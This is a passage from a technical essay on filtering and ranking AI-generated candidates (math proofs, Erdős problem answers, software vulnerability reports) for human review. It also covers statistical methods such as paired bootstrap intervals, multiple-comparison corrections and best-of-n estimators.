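The limit on lost valid candidates is necessary because losing them barely raises the number of reviews per valid result. If the filter rejects 70.4% of invalid candidates, losing 10% of the valid ones instead of 5% raises that number only from 16.3 to 17.1. A filter that kept only the highest-scoring candidate might need just one review per valid result, but it would lose the other 19 valid candidates.

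The limit also affects which score is better. Suppose the alarm score from earlier puts half of the invalid candidates at the bottom, and the clearance score puts half of the valid ones at the top. If a team can lose only one of its 20 valid candidates, it can reject 52.5% of the invalid ones with the alarm score but only 10% with the clearance score. It would then need about 25 reviews per valid result with the alarm score and 47 with the clearance score. But a team with time for only ten reviews would find ten valid results with the clearance score and probably none with the alarm score.

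### Proposing errors, then checking them

Nie and colleagues' own verifier, OSVerify, works in four steps and relies on the idea that checking a specific reported error is easier than finding an error in a long proof.

1. A language model splits the solution in two, then splits each part again unless it is already a single step. With the whole solution, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
2. For each piece, the model reads the full problem and solution and lists possible errors in that piece.
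3. A validator considers each proposed error 16 times. Each time, it decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
4. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any of its proposed errors receives. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

A longer list of accusations makes OSVerify more likely to find a real error, but also more likely to reject a valid solution. If a valid solution attracts three false accusations and the validator wrongly confirms each with a probability of 2%, independently, OSVerify rejects the solution about 6% of the time. The validator therefore needs a very strict standard for confirming accusations.

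The researchers tested the method on three sets of mathematical solutions. Putnam100 has 50 official solutions to problems from the Putnam, a North American university competition, and 58 invalid solutions written by language models. Hard2Verify has 37 valid and 163 invalid solutions to competition problems, all written by models. FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid and 59 invalid solutions to research-level problems, some by people and some by models.

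The main alternative was voting, in which a model judges the whole solution 16 times and the score is the share of "reject" verdicts. The table shows the percentage of invalid solutions that each method rejected when gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, made the judgments. The last column uses a version of the validator trained further on about 1,700 labelled errors.

| Solutions | Valid solutions lost, at most | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
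|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.8% |
| Putnam100 | 5% | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Putnam100 | 10% | 45.5% | 77.9% | 92.3% |
| Hard2Verify | 0% | 60.9% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Hard2Verify | 5% | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Hard2Verify | 10% | 75.6% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 0% | 29.5% | 50.4% | 57.8% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 5% | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 10% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 62.7% |

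The 38.4% and 70.4% in the earlier example are the Putnam100 results at a 5% loss. On the research-level problems, the same calculation gives a smaller saving, from about 34 reviews per valid result to 23. The advantage also depends on the model. With GPT-5 mini on Hard2Verify, voting rejected 82.9% of invalid solutions at a 5% loss, and OSVerify rejected 85.7%.

A single valid solution can produce a zero in the table. If it gets the highest possible score, a filter that must keep every valid solution can't reject anything. Even the 5% limit allows the loss of only two valid solutions on Putnam100 and one on each of the other sets, so the labels need to be correct. When the researchers rechecked Hard2Verify, they found that 5 of the 42 solutions labelled valid were invalid.

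The Putnam100 results may also overstate how well verifiers perform. All of the set's valid solutions are official ones and all of its invalid ones come from language models, so a verifier could benefit from recognizing model-written text. Extra training helped far more on this set than on the other two, which fits that explanation, although the training data also included other Putnam problems. The Hard2Verify comparison doesn't have this weakness.

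### More votes and new thresholds

Taking more votes from the same judge is a simple alternative to OSVerify, but it soon stops helping. At a 5% loss, using 64 votes instead of 16 lowered the share of invalid solutions rejected from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and left it at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. As with the repeated judgments of command-line tasks, extra votes don't remove errors the judge makes every time.

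Extra votes on the proposed errors did help under the strictest limit, which allows no valid solutions to be lost. On FirstProof-Eval, going from 10 votes per error to 30 raised the share of invalid solutions rejected from 38.7% to 56.5%. The threshold under a strict limit depends on the few valid solutions with the worst scores, so one unlucky set of votes can move it.

OSVerify uses a lot of computation, about 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify, but its advantage doesn't come only from using more tokens. On Putnam100, with both methods using about 128,000 tokens per solution and at a 5% loss, OSVerify rejected 86.2% of invalid solutions, while voting rejected 41.4%.

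A more serious problem with the main results is that the researchers chose each threshold using the same solutions they used to measure performance. A team with new candidates doesn't know which are valid, so it has to set the threshold in advance. The researchers tried this on Putnam100, using 100 other valid Putnam solutions to set the threshold. They wanted to be 90% sure of losing no more than 5% of valid solutions, which meant the threshold could reject at most one of the 100.

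This left voting with no usable threshold, because at least two of the 100 valid solutions had received 16 "reject" votes out of 16. Voting therefore rejected none of the 58 invalid test solutions. OSVerify could still reject solutions with a unanimously confirmed error. It rejected 45 of the 58 (77.6%) and wrongly rejected 2 of the 50 valid ones (4%). With a 10% target, voting rejected 17 invalid solutions and OSVerify rejected 47.

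This is better evidence for OSVerify than the main results are, though it covers only one benchmark. Losing 2 of 50 is compatible with a true loss rate as high as about 14%. A threshold set on Putnam solutions may not suit research papers, where a competent author leaves out more steps.

Research papers also show why the validator has to separate serious errors from minor ones. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in an area of mathematics. It found mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed, but the main conclusions held after the mistakes were corrected. A filter that rejected every paper with a real mistake would have discarded all 11.

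### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The assumption that 2% of candidates are valid is realistic for some open problems. Thomas Bloom's online database collects more than a thousand problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on the 700 still listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia includes a verifier that checks proofs written in ordinary language.

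| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that the AI considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people judged technically correct | 63 |
| Answers to the question that Erdős intended | 13 |
| Answers not found in earlier literature | 4 |

Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed the 212 answers to 27, which specialists then studied closely. Twelve of the 212 were too ambiguous to grade. Reviewers had to look at about 16 answers for each of the 13 useful ones and 53 for each new solution, and some answers needed several rounds of review.

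Nobody reviewed the other 488 problems by hand. If none of them had a valid answer, the AI stage rejected 71% of the invalid candidates. A few valid answers among the 488 would hardly change that figure, but they would greatly change the share of valid answers lost. If there were five, the verifier would have lost 5 of 18 valid answers, or 28%. The amount of work in the review queue is therefore known quite well, but the share of valid answers lost is unknown unless someone checks a sample of the rejected answers.

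The human stages could lose valid answers too. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the quick screening may have been noisy. When five mathematicians graded the original answer to problem 1051, four called it correct and one called it wrong. They still disagreed after discussing it, because the dispute was about how much detail a proof needs. The team eventually used the output of another run, which became the most interesting of the four new solutions. If a single quick reviewer had taken the stricter view, the study might have lost this result.

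Even a perfect test of correctness would have left the team with 63 technically correct answers to review. Fifty of them solved a version of the problem that Erdős didn't intend, often a trivial one. The team would still have had to examine nearly 5 answers for each useful one and 16 for each new one. Checking the literature and the intended meaning took longer than anything else. At one point the team had nine apparently new solutions, but further searches and advice from outside experts reduced them to four.

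Computer-checked proofs don't remove this work, because the check doesn't establish that the formal statement matches the intended problem or that the result is new (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, *From Solvers to Research*, 2026). But experts can do part of it before the model starts. For Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. GPT-6 Astra, the only model whose score the summary gives, solved 3%, or about two problems. If the problem is well chosen and its formal statement is faithful, nobody has to read the failed attempts.

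Models are also now much stronger than the agent that Feng and colleagues used, which found four new solutions that they themselves considered modest. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI released results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science in August 2026, with Lean certificates for all ten. The numbers in the Erdős table come from one agent on one list, and a stronger model would change the share of valid answers at every stage.

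### A queue of possible security flaws

In Anthropic's queue of possible software vulnerabilities, by contrast, most of the candidates that people check are valid, but there are far more than people can handle. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by May 2026 and found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical.

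External security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. The firms reproduce each flaw, assess its severity and write a report for the software's maintainers.

Anthropic (2026) also publishes a dashboard covering flaws of every severity. The table compares its November figures with those from May, most of which appear in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

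| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

At a validity rate of 94.2%, the firms need 1.06 checks per real flaw, so even a perfect filter for false alarms would save them about 6% of their work on candidates like these. A ranking can still help by putting severe flaws first, as Anthropic asks the firms to do. In the May figures, they confirmed one high or critical flaw for every 1.6 candidates they checked from the top two severity levels.

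It is unclear how much better this is than random picking, because people have checked so few of the lower-rated candidates. Differences between the May figures suggest that the firms had checked about 150 of the 16,817 candidates rated medium or low, or less than 1%. Roughly 94% of those checked were real, but the published totals don't show how many turned out to be severe.

Reporting confirmed flaws is also a bottleneck. By November, the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but maintainers had received only 1,862 of the reports that went through outside review. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report others. Maintainers are short of time too, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic promises to try to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a large number of reports to one project.

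### Whether the checked flaws represent the rest

Anthropic estimated from the May figures that the 6,202 candidates rated high or critical contained nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity. The estimate applies the 62.4% confirmation rate among the 1,752 checked candidates to the whole group, which is reasonable if the 4,450 unchecked candidates are similar. If the unchecked candidates were confirmed at half that rate, the total would be about 2,500.

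According to Help Net Security, the software security company Echo thinks the checked candidates were unlikely to be a random selection, so their high validity rate may hold only for the strongest candidates. The concern is sound, since Anthropic prioritizes severe flaws. The published figures don't show how the firms' cases were chosen within the high and critical group.

Later results are somewhat reassuring. About 96% of the 4,476 candidates that the firms checked between May and November were real, up from 91% earlier. The rate should have fallen if the firms had been working through a fixed pile, starting with the most convincing candidates. But the pile also grew by nearly 15,000 candidates, some of them from newer models, so the older ones could still include a weaker group. Checking a few hundred unchecked candidates at random would be a much better test.

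The model's ratings have been least reliable on severity. Help Net Security compares its severity ratings with later assessments of 27 flaws that had received official identifiers. The ratings differed for 14 flaws, and the model had overstated the severity of 13 of those. Only one of the eight flaws it rated "critical" kept that rating. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar gap in a larger comparison. Among the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

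Exaggerated severity ratings harm a ranking mainly when the exaggeration is uneven, because that changes the order. For example, the model rated a flaw in the workflow software Temporal as critical, but Temporal's maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need privileged access. Ranking by the model's ratings would have put that flaw near the front of the queue, displacing a more serious one.

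Critics also question the 94.2% figure. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck points to 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck puts the duplicates at 4.4% of all 37,966 candidates, but they make up more than a fifth of the 7,349 findings in the ledger.

In Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the true positive rate counts a flaw as real even if someone has already reported it or its maintainers don't intend to fix it. Duplicates therefore don't show that the firms' verdicts were wrong, but they do mean that the 6,009 confirmed findings include fewer than 6,009 new and useful discoveries. Anthropic calls the rate only one proxy for impact and considers patches more reliable, although they take time to arrive. It also removed many duplicates from its November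 count of reported flaws.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of the dispute, concludes that VulnCheck's criticism is partly right and partly based on a reading that Anthropic's figures don't support. For example, VulnCheck emphasizes that the ledger marks only 217 findings as fixed, whereas the dashboard counts 629 patches. KIberblick also notes that outsiders can't measure what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. But VulnCheck is right that the two public counts are hard to reconcile.

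Reports that skip outside review give a rare view of how maintainers judge the model's unfiltered output. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described human validation as the bottleneck and introduced OSS Scanner. Kovacs (2026) explains in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that the service sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them. Maintainers no longer have to wait for a security firm, but they have to check the reports themselves.

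Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 such reports by the time of VulnCheck's article. Its maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet decided on 9. The 25 decisions work out to about four checks per accepted vulnerability, compared with 1.06 in the firms' queue. One project can't represent thousands of others, and firms and maintainers apply different tests, since a firm can count a flaw as real even when the maintainers consider it outside their security model. But the maintainers' decisions determine whether anyone fixes the software, so a filter for their queue would have to predict which reports they will accept.

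## Comparing rankings with uncertainty

Curl's maintainers accepted 6 of the 25 reports they had decided on, about one in four. With so few decisions, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in nine to nearly one in two. Comparisons between rankings often have the same weakness, because a small budget covers few items and the result depends on the even fewer errors among them. The uncertainty is easiest to measure on a test set where every item's outcome is known, which is rarely true of a live queue.

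### How noisy recall is at a small budget

Gemma gave 1,319 maths answers, but recall is calculated only from the 80 that were wrong. With 66 reviews, the probe caught 39 of these errors, or 48.8%. If each error had the same independent chance of being caught, the standard error of that figure would be $\sqrt{0.488\times0.512/80}$, or 5.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 11 points either way. Gulati and Wunder use the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small counts and here runs from 38.1% to 59.5%. Narrowing the 95% interval to 5 points either way would take about 380 errors, or some 6,300 answers at Gemma's error rate.

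The catches aren't really independent, because the answers compete for a fixed number of reviews. Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2022), in *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves*, deal with this problem in drug screening. There, a program scores thousands of chemical compounds and a laboratory tests the most promising ones. The hit enrichment curve plots the share of active compounds found against the share tested, so it is recall at budget under another name. They use a variance formula by Jiang and Zhao:

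$$\text{Var}(\text{recall})\approx\frac{R(1-R)}{W}\left[1-2e_b+\frac{e_b^2\,b(1-b)}{\pi R(1-R)}\right]$$

Here $R$ is recall, $W$ is the number of errors, $b$ is the budget fraction, $\pi$ is the prevalence, and $e_b$ is the probability that an answer at the cutoff is wrong. The part before the brackets is the simple formula. If $e_b$ were 30% for Gemma, the standard error would be 4.6 points instead of 5.6.

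Smaller budgets provide even fewer reviews for comparing rankings. A 1% budget for Gemma's answers is 13 reviews, so one more error caught by chance raises precision by nearly 8 percentage points. In Ash and Hughes-Oliver's example, 0.1% of the compounds was only three, and no comparison at that budget was conclusive.

### Why overlapping intervals don't settle it

For Qwen's answers to GSM8K, the probe caught 43 of 107 errors and the judge caught 33. Their separate Wilson intervals, 31% to 50% and 23% to 40%, overlap considerably, but the interval for the difference is 1.9 to 17.8 percentage points, which excludes zero.

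The probe and the judge ranked the same answers, so only errors that one caught and the other missed affect the difference between them. If they caught 28 of the same errors, the probe caught 15 that the judge missed, and the judge caught 5 that the probe missed. The difference calculated from those 20 errors would be 9.3 points, plus or minus 8.0. Treating the results as coming from separate sets of answers would widen the margin to 12.8 points, and the interval would then include zero.

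Ash and Hughes-Oliver's data set had 85 active compounds among about 3,200. With a tenth of the compounds tested, a method that combined two scores found 5 more active compounds than Surflex-dock, the better of the two alone, which is a lead of 5.9 percentage points in the share found. Treating the methods as independent gives this lead a standard error of 6.1 points, but including the correlation between them reduces it to 2.5 points.

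### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap takes account of this correlation without needing a formula for it. For Gemma's answers, it works like this:

1. Choose the budget, here 66 reviews, and keep both sets of scores fixed.
2. Draw 1,319 answers at random from the test set, with replacement. Some answers will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Rank the drawn answers by the first score, take the lowest 66 and calculate recall. Then do the same with the second score, using the same drawn answers.
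4. Subtract one recall from the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (Gulati and Wunder use 2,000 draws). The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

The re-ranking in step 3 keeps the budget constant. Without it, a draw would typically contain between 50 and 82 of the originally flagged answers, so the comparison would mix different budgets.

**Stratified draws.** A plain draw also changes the number of errors, typically to between 63 and 97. The highest possible recall with 66 reviews would then vary from 100% down to 68%, however good the score is. Gulati and Wunder avoid this by drawing 80 answers from the errors and 1,239 from the correct answers. The interval applies to queues with about the same prevalence of errors. If prevalence could change, a team should let it vary in the draws or repeat the analysis at several values.

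**Ties at the cutoff.** Gemma's judge produced only 144 distinct scores for the 1,319 answers, so a cutoff can fall inside a group of equal scores. Breaking ties by file order makes the result depend on how the file was sorted. Suppose 60 reviews go to answers below the tied score and catch 30 errors, leaving 6 reviews for 20 tied answers, 5 of them wrong. Choosing 6 at random would catch $6\times5/20=1.5$ more errors on average, so expected recall is 31.5/80, or 39.4%. Choosing by file order could catch anywhere from 30 to 35 errors in total. In Gulati and Wunder's data, at most two answers tied at the 5% cutoff, but as many as 56 did at other budgets. The bootstrap also creates ties, since it can draw the same answer twice.

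**Related items.** When several answers concern the same document or question, the draw should take whole documents or questions. Suppose a test set has eight answers about each of 100 documents, and outcomes for the same document have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of an average is then $1+7\times0.2=2.4$ times what it would be for unrelated answers, so the 800 answers give only about as much precision as 333 unrelated ones. An interval that ignores the correlation would be much too narrow.

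Park and colleagues resample in this way. Their 720 constructed answers came from 120 source facts, with four or eight answers per fact, so each draw takes whole facts and re-ranks all their answers. At a 20% budget, the value queue left 16.5 points fewer errors uncorrected than the risk queue, with an interval of 16.0 to 16.8. The intervals for the separate queues show only how results varied across 32 random seeds with the same facts. The interval from resampling facts is probably narrow because the researchers gave each fact a similar set of errors, and it can't reflect any difference between those errors and real ones.

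### Reading several budgets, or picking the best one

Suppose a graph compares two equally good rankings at 25 budgets, with a separate 95% interval at each. If the results at each budget were independent, the probability of at least one false difference would be 72%. The real probability is lower because neighbouring budgets share most of their reviewed items, but it can still be far above 5%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% among the comparisons. With 25 budgets, each interval extends 3.09 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. For the six settings in which Gulati and Wunder compared the probe and the judge, it extends 2.64. Qwen's 9.3-point lead on GSM8K is about 2.3 standard errors above zero, so it would no longer be conclusive.

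Bonferroni's correction is wider than necessary when results are correlated. Ash and Hughes-Oliver recommend simultaneous bands of a kind called sup-t, which are meant to contain the whole true curve 95% of the time. A bootstrap version measures how far each draw's difference lies from the original estimate at every budget, in standard errors, and records the largest of these distances. The 95th percentile of the recorded distances, $c$, then replaces 1.96 at every budget:

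$$\text{difference}(b)\pm c\cdot\text{SE}(b).$$

Ash and Hughes-Oliver find $c$ by simulating from the estimated joint distribution instead of resampling. In their simulations, bands of this type, with a small adjustment for low counts, covered the true curves about as often as intended and were narrower than Bonferroni bands.

On the drug data, the simultaneous bands were not much wider than the separate intervals. They showed that the weakest method, ICM, was worse than the other two at budgets between 2% and 50%. The combined method's 5-compound lead over Surflex-dock was less certain. Its p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good) was 0.021 on its own, but 0.062 after adjusting for the nine comparisons. At a 1% budget, the combined method found one fewer compound than Surflex-dock.

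Choosing the best ranking after seeing the results also inflates its estimated performance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose a team tests ten equally good rankings, and each recall figure has an independent standard error of 5.6 points. The highest figure will be about 8.6 points too high on average, because the expected maximum of ten normal draws is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because the rankings share a test set, the excess is about 6 points.

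Searching for the best budget has the same effect. *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening* proposes judging a drug-screening model by its highest ratio of hits to random expectation at any tested fraction. The maximum usually occurs at a very small fraction, where the interval is often very wide, so the paper suggests reporting the lower end. That is more cautious, but a lower bound calculated only for the fraction with the highest ratio would still not account for the search across fractions.

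Fixing the budget in advance avoids the problem without any drawback, and the number of available reviewers often determines the budget anyway. A team that has to choose between rankings can use half of its test set to pick one and the other half to measure its performance. For Gemma's answers, this would leave 40 errors for the final measurement and widen the interval to about 15 points either way.

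### Choosing a verifier on the wrong errors

A held-out set corrects for luck in the choice, but it doesn't help if the test contains the wrong kind of error. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* measured how much such a test can mislead. Each of 400 videos came with a true statement and two false ones. One false statement denied that an event happened. The other got a detail of the event wrong, such as calling some jars fully visible when they were partly hidden. The verifier had to pick the true statement from a pair, so guessing would be right half the time.

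The researchers compared eight candidates, made up of four models that each answered either directly or after written reasoning. They picked the candidate that did best on 320 videos, tested it on the other 80, and repeated this over many splits. The table shows average accuracy on the test videos.

| Verifier chosen for its accuracy on | Accuracy on wrong details | Accuracy on denials |
|---|---|---|
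| Denials | 54.1% | 81.9% |
| Wrong details | 63.0% | 55.8% |

If the task is to catch wrong details, choosing a verifier by its score on denials lowers performance by 8.9 points (95% interval 2.5 to 15.3), and the chosen verifier does hardly better than guessing. This method always chose InternVL answering directly. In a separate check, that model could reject 75% of denials without seeing the video, so much of its denial score didn't come from checking what happened.

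The interval comes from a bootstrap that resamples whole videos and chooses the verifier again in each resample, to account for the chance that a slightly different set of videos would favour another candidate. The researchers had already seen the candidates' accuracies when they planned this analysis, but they fixed its rules before calculating the loss. On a single split into two halves, the estimated loss was 4.75 points and the interval included zero.

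Wrong details were also the more realistic test. Of 100 wrong answers by another model, 73 had wrong content and 3 denied the event. In the earlier test with five of that model's answers per video, the verifier chosen using wrong details beat random choice by 10 points, while the one chosen using denials beat it by about 5.

### Drawing a best-of-n curve from one pool

Measuring best-of-64 directly takes 64 new answers for each trial. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, describes a method that needs fewer answers. The method generates one pool of $N$ answers per question and averages the best-of-$n$ result over every subset of size $n$.

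There is no need to list the subsets. Sort the pool from the lowest score to the highest, and let $y_i$ be the true quality of the answer in position $i$. That answer wins a subset only if the other $n-1$ members come from the $i-1$ answers below it, so

$$\text{estimate}_n=\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,y_i.$$

For example, a pool might contain five answers that are, from lowest to highest score, wrong, right, wrong, right and right. For $n=2$ there are ten pairs, and the answers in positions 1 to 5 have the higher score in 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of them. The right answers account for $1+3+4=8$ pairs, so the estimate is 80%. It is 60% for $n=1$, 90% for $n=3$, and 100% for $n=4$ and $n=5$. If answers tie, each should get the average of their weights.

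The estimate is unbiased for every $n$ up to $N$, and the same samples can be used for every $n$, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains. But the estimates are not equally precise, because the top answer has a weight of $n/N$, so fewer answers determine the result as $n$ grows. For a pool of 100, the last column of the table gives the number of equally weighted answers that would produce an estimate about as noisy (1 divided by the sum of the squared weights).

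| $n$ | Weight of the top answer | Equivalent number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 2 | 2% | 75 |
| 10 | 10% | 18 |
| 50 | 50% | 3 |
| 100 | 100% | 1 |

At $n=100$, the estimate for each question is the quality of one answer. The curve can look smooth up to that point because neighbouring values of $n$ use nearly the same answers, so smoothness doesn't indicate precision. Like predictions from the ROC curve, the end of the curve depends on the few answers in roughly the top $1/n$ of scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the gain from one more sample depends on how quality changes within that band. Bootstrapping the pool can't fix this, because it never produces an answer with a higher score than any already in the pool.

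Coverage has a similar estimator, $1-\binom{N-c}{n}/\binom{N}{n}$, where $c$ is the number of correct answers in the pool. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends a pool two to four times the largest $n$ for this estimate. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, so its true coverage with 100 samples is 63%. The exact formula in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives a standard error for that question of 48 points with a pool of 100, 30 with 200 and 20 with 400. Averaging over 100 such questions would divide each figure by ten.

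### Questions, samples, training runs and judges

A team can reduce the noise from sampling by generating more answers per question, but this does little about the choice of questions. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a model solves half of them with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1. Accuracy varies between questions with a variance of 0.16, and a single attempt adds a sampling variance of 0.09. With $k$ attempts at each question,

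$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{0.16+0.09/k}{100}}.$$

With 100 questions, the standard error is 5.0 points with one attempt per question and 4.1 with twenty. Using 400 questions with one attempt each reduces it to 2.5 and takes a fifth as many attempts as running 100 questions twenty times. If the aim is only to measure performance on these 100 questions, the between-question variance of 0.16 drops out, and twenty attempts give a standard error of 0.7. Measuring performance on these questions therefore requires a different interval from estimating performance on the wider population of questions. The same reasoning applies to comparing two rankings or selectors, using the difference between their results on each question.

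Gulati and Wunder's bootstrap keeps the generated answers and the trained probe fixed, so it leaves out variation from training. When they retrained parts of the probe from different random starts, the AUROC of the individual networks had a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.014. The probe's AUROC lead over the judge for Gemma on GSM8K was 0.030, with a standard error of about 0.016 from the choice of questions. The final probe varies less than the individual networks because it averages five of them. A team that plans to use one particular trained probe needs to consider only the variation across questions, but a claim that probes of this kind beat judges should also account for variation from retraining.

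Judges' scores contain both random noise and consistent errors. In best-of-n, an answer can win through a lucky score, so the winning score overstates its quality. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) collects several independent scores for each answer and uses different scores for selection and evaluation. With three scores, it chooses the winner by the first two and evaluates it with the third, then rotates the roles and averages the three results.

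The rotated estimate removes the bias but is noisier on each question. If two answers are equally good and each has three scores, its typical error is 0.68 of the judge's standard deviation, compared with 0.58 for the winner's average score. Averaging over 100 questions reduces the rotated estimate's error to about 0.07 standard deviations, but the winner's average remains too high by 0.33 on average, no matter how many questions there are.

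The rotated estimate applies to a selector that uses two scores per answer, not three. Shah and Li prove that no estimate from a table of $K$ scores per answer can be unbiased in general for a selector that uses all $K$. Scoring the winner once more gives an unbiased estimate.

Fresh scores don't remove a judge's consistent mistakes. *WebGPT* evaluated its winners with a second reward model trained on separate data, which predicted human preferences well up to $n=64$. The paper expects even this model to be too generous at large enough $n$. Human labels are a stronger check. In the video study, the better-chosen verifier led by 5.0 to 5.5 points when a language model graded the answers, depending on how unclear cases were treated, and by 5.7 points with human-audited labels.

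### A worked report

The comparison of scores for Gemma's maths answers fits in a short table. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| | |
|---|---|
| Test set | 1,319 GSM8K answers, all marked against an answer key |
| Budget | 66 reviews (5.0%) |
| Error prevalence | 80 errors (6.1%) |
| Random baseline | 4 errors, recall 5.0% |
| Oracle baseline and ceiling | 66 errors, recall 82.5% |
| Judge | 21 errors, recall 26.3% (17.9% to 36.8%) |
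| Probe | 39 errors, recall 48.8% (38.1% to 59.5%) |
| Paired difference | 18 errors, 22.5 points (12.5 to 30.0) |
| Cost of either ranking | 66 reviews and a judging prompt for every answer |
| Extra cost of the probe | Access to the model's internals and 7,466 labelled answers |
| Variation in the paired interval | Choice of test questions only |
| Other comparisons | Six settings and seven budgets, with no correction |

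The oracle finds 62 more errors than random picking. The probe gets 56% of that gain and the judge 27%. The difference between the probe and the judge is about five standard errors, so it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 42 combinations of setting and budget.

Counting the extra work each method requires can reverse a comparison that looks clear at equal budgets. Vijayavallabh found that choosing among samples beat a rival method when both gave the same guarantee against copying protected text, but lost when both used the same amount of computation. For Gemma's answers, the main extra work is labeling. Without an answer key, producing all 7,466 labels would take about as many checks as 113 batches of 66 reviews.

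Those checks would find about 430 errors among the training answers. Checking 113 batches ranked by the judge instead would have found about 2,370, if each batch came from another 1,319 answers like these. Ranking by the probe would find 18 more errors per batch than ranking by the judge, so it would take another 108 batches to close the gap of about 1,940. The paired interval for the probe's lead runs from 10 to 24 errors per batch, so closing the gap could take as few as 81 batches or as many as 194.

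## Estimating missed errors when only some items are checked

Gulati and Wunder could count the 41 errors that the probe missed in Gemma's maths answers because an answer key covered all 1,319 of them. In a live queue, a team learns the outcome only for the answers that someone reviews, which are the ones ranked as most likely to be wrong. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes it in medicine, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery doctors can observe.

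Suppose a team has 1,000 answers, reviews the 100 with the lowest scores and finds 40 errors. Precision at budget is 40%, but recall depends on how many of the 900 unreviewed answers are wrong. It could be anywhere from about 4%, if they are all wrong, to 100%, if they are all correct. The identity that converts recall into a residual error rate does not help, because it requires the error prevalence, which is also unknown.

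Results from hard cases don't carry over to ordinary ones. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a language model flagged unsupported statements in other models' replies. For one style of prompt, 67% of its flags were right in a sample of 81 hard cases, compared with 23 of 24 (96%) in a representative sample.

### Checking a random sample of the rest

The team can estimate how many of the other 900 answers are wrong by checking a random 50 of them. If 2 of the 50 are wrong (4%), the estimate is 36 errors among the 900, which gives an estimated recall of 40/76, or 53%.

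An estimate based on two errors is very uncertain. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, runs from 0.5% to 13.7%, or about 4 to 123 errors among the 900. Recall could therefore be from about 25% to 91%. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) compared several intervals for document searches, such as those lawyers run before a trial. The one he recommends is designed for 95% coverage on average instead of as a minimum, but here it still runs from roughly 8 to 108 errors.

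Very small samples tend to make the ranking look better than it is. If 4% of the 900 answers are wrong, a random sample of 10 will contain no errors about two-thirds of the time, and the estimated recall will be 100%. Webber notes that this gives people who evaluate their own searches a perverse incentive to check very little. Reporting the interval removes that incentive, because after 10 checks with no errors, the interval still extends down to 13% recall.

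Recall estimates can also be too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among 100,000 others, so its recall is 25%. Sampling 100 of the retrieved documents and 100 of the others gives an average estimate of 31%. The average is too high because a sample with one too few of the missed documents raises the estimate by more than a sample with one too many lowers it.

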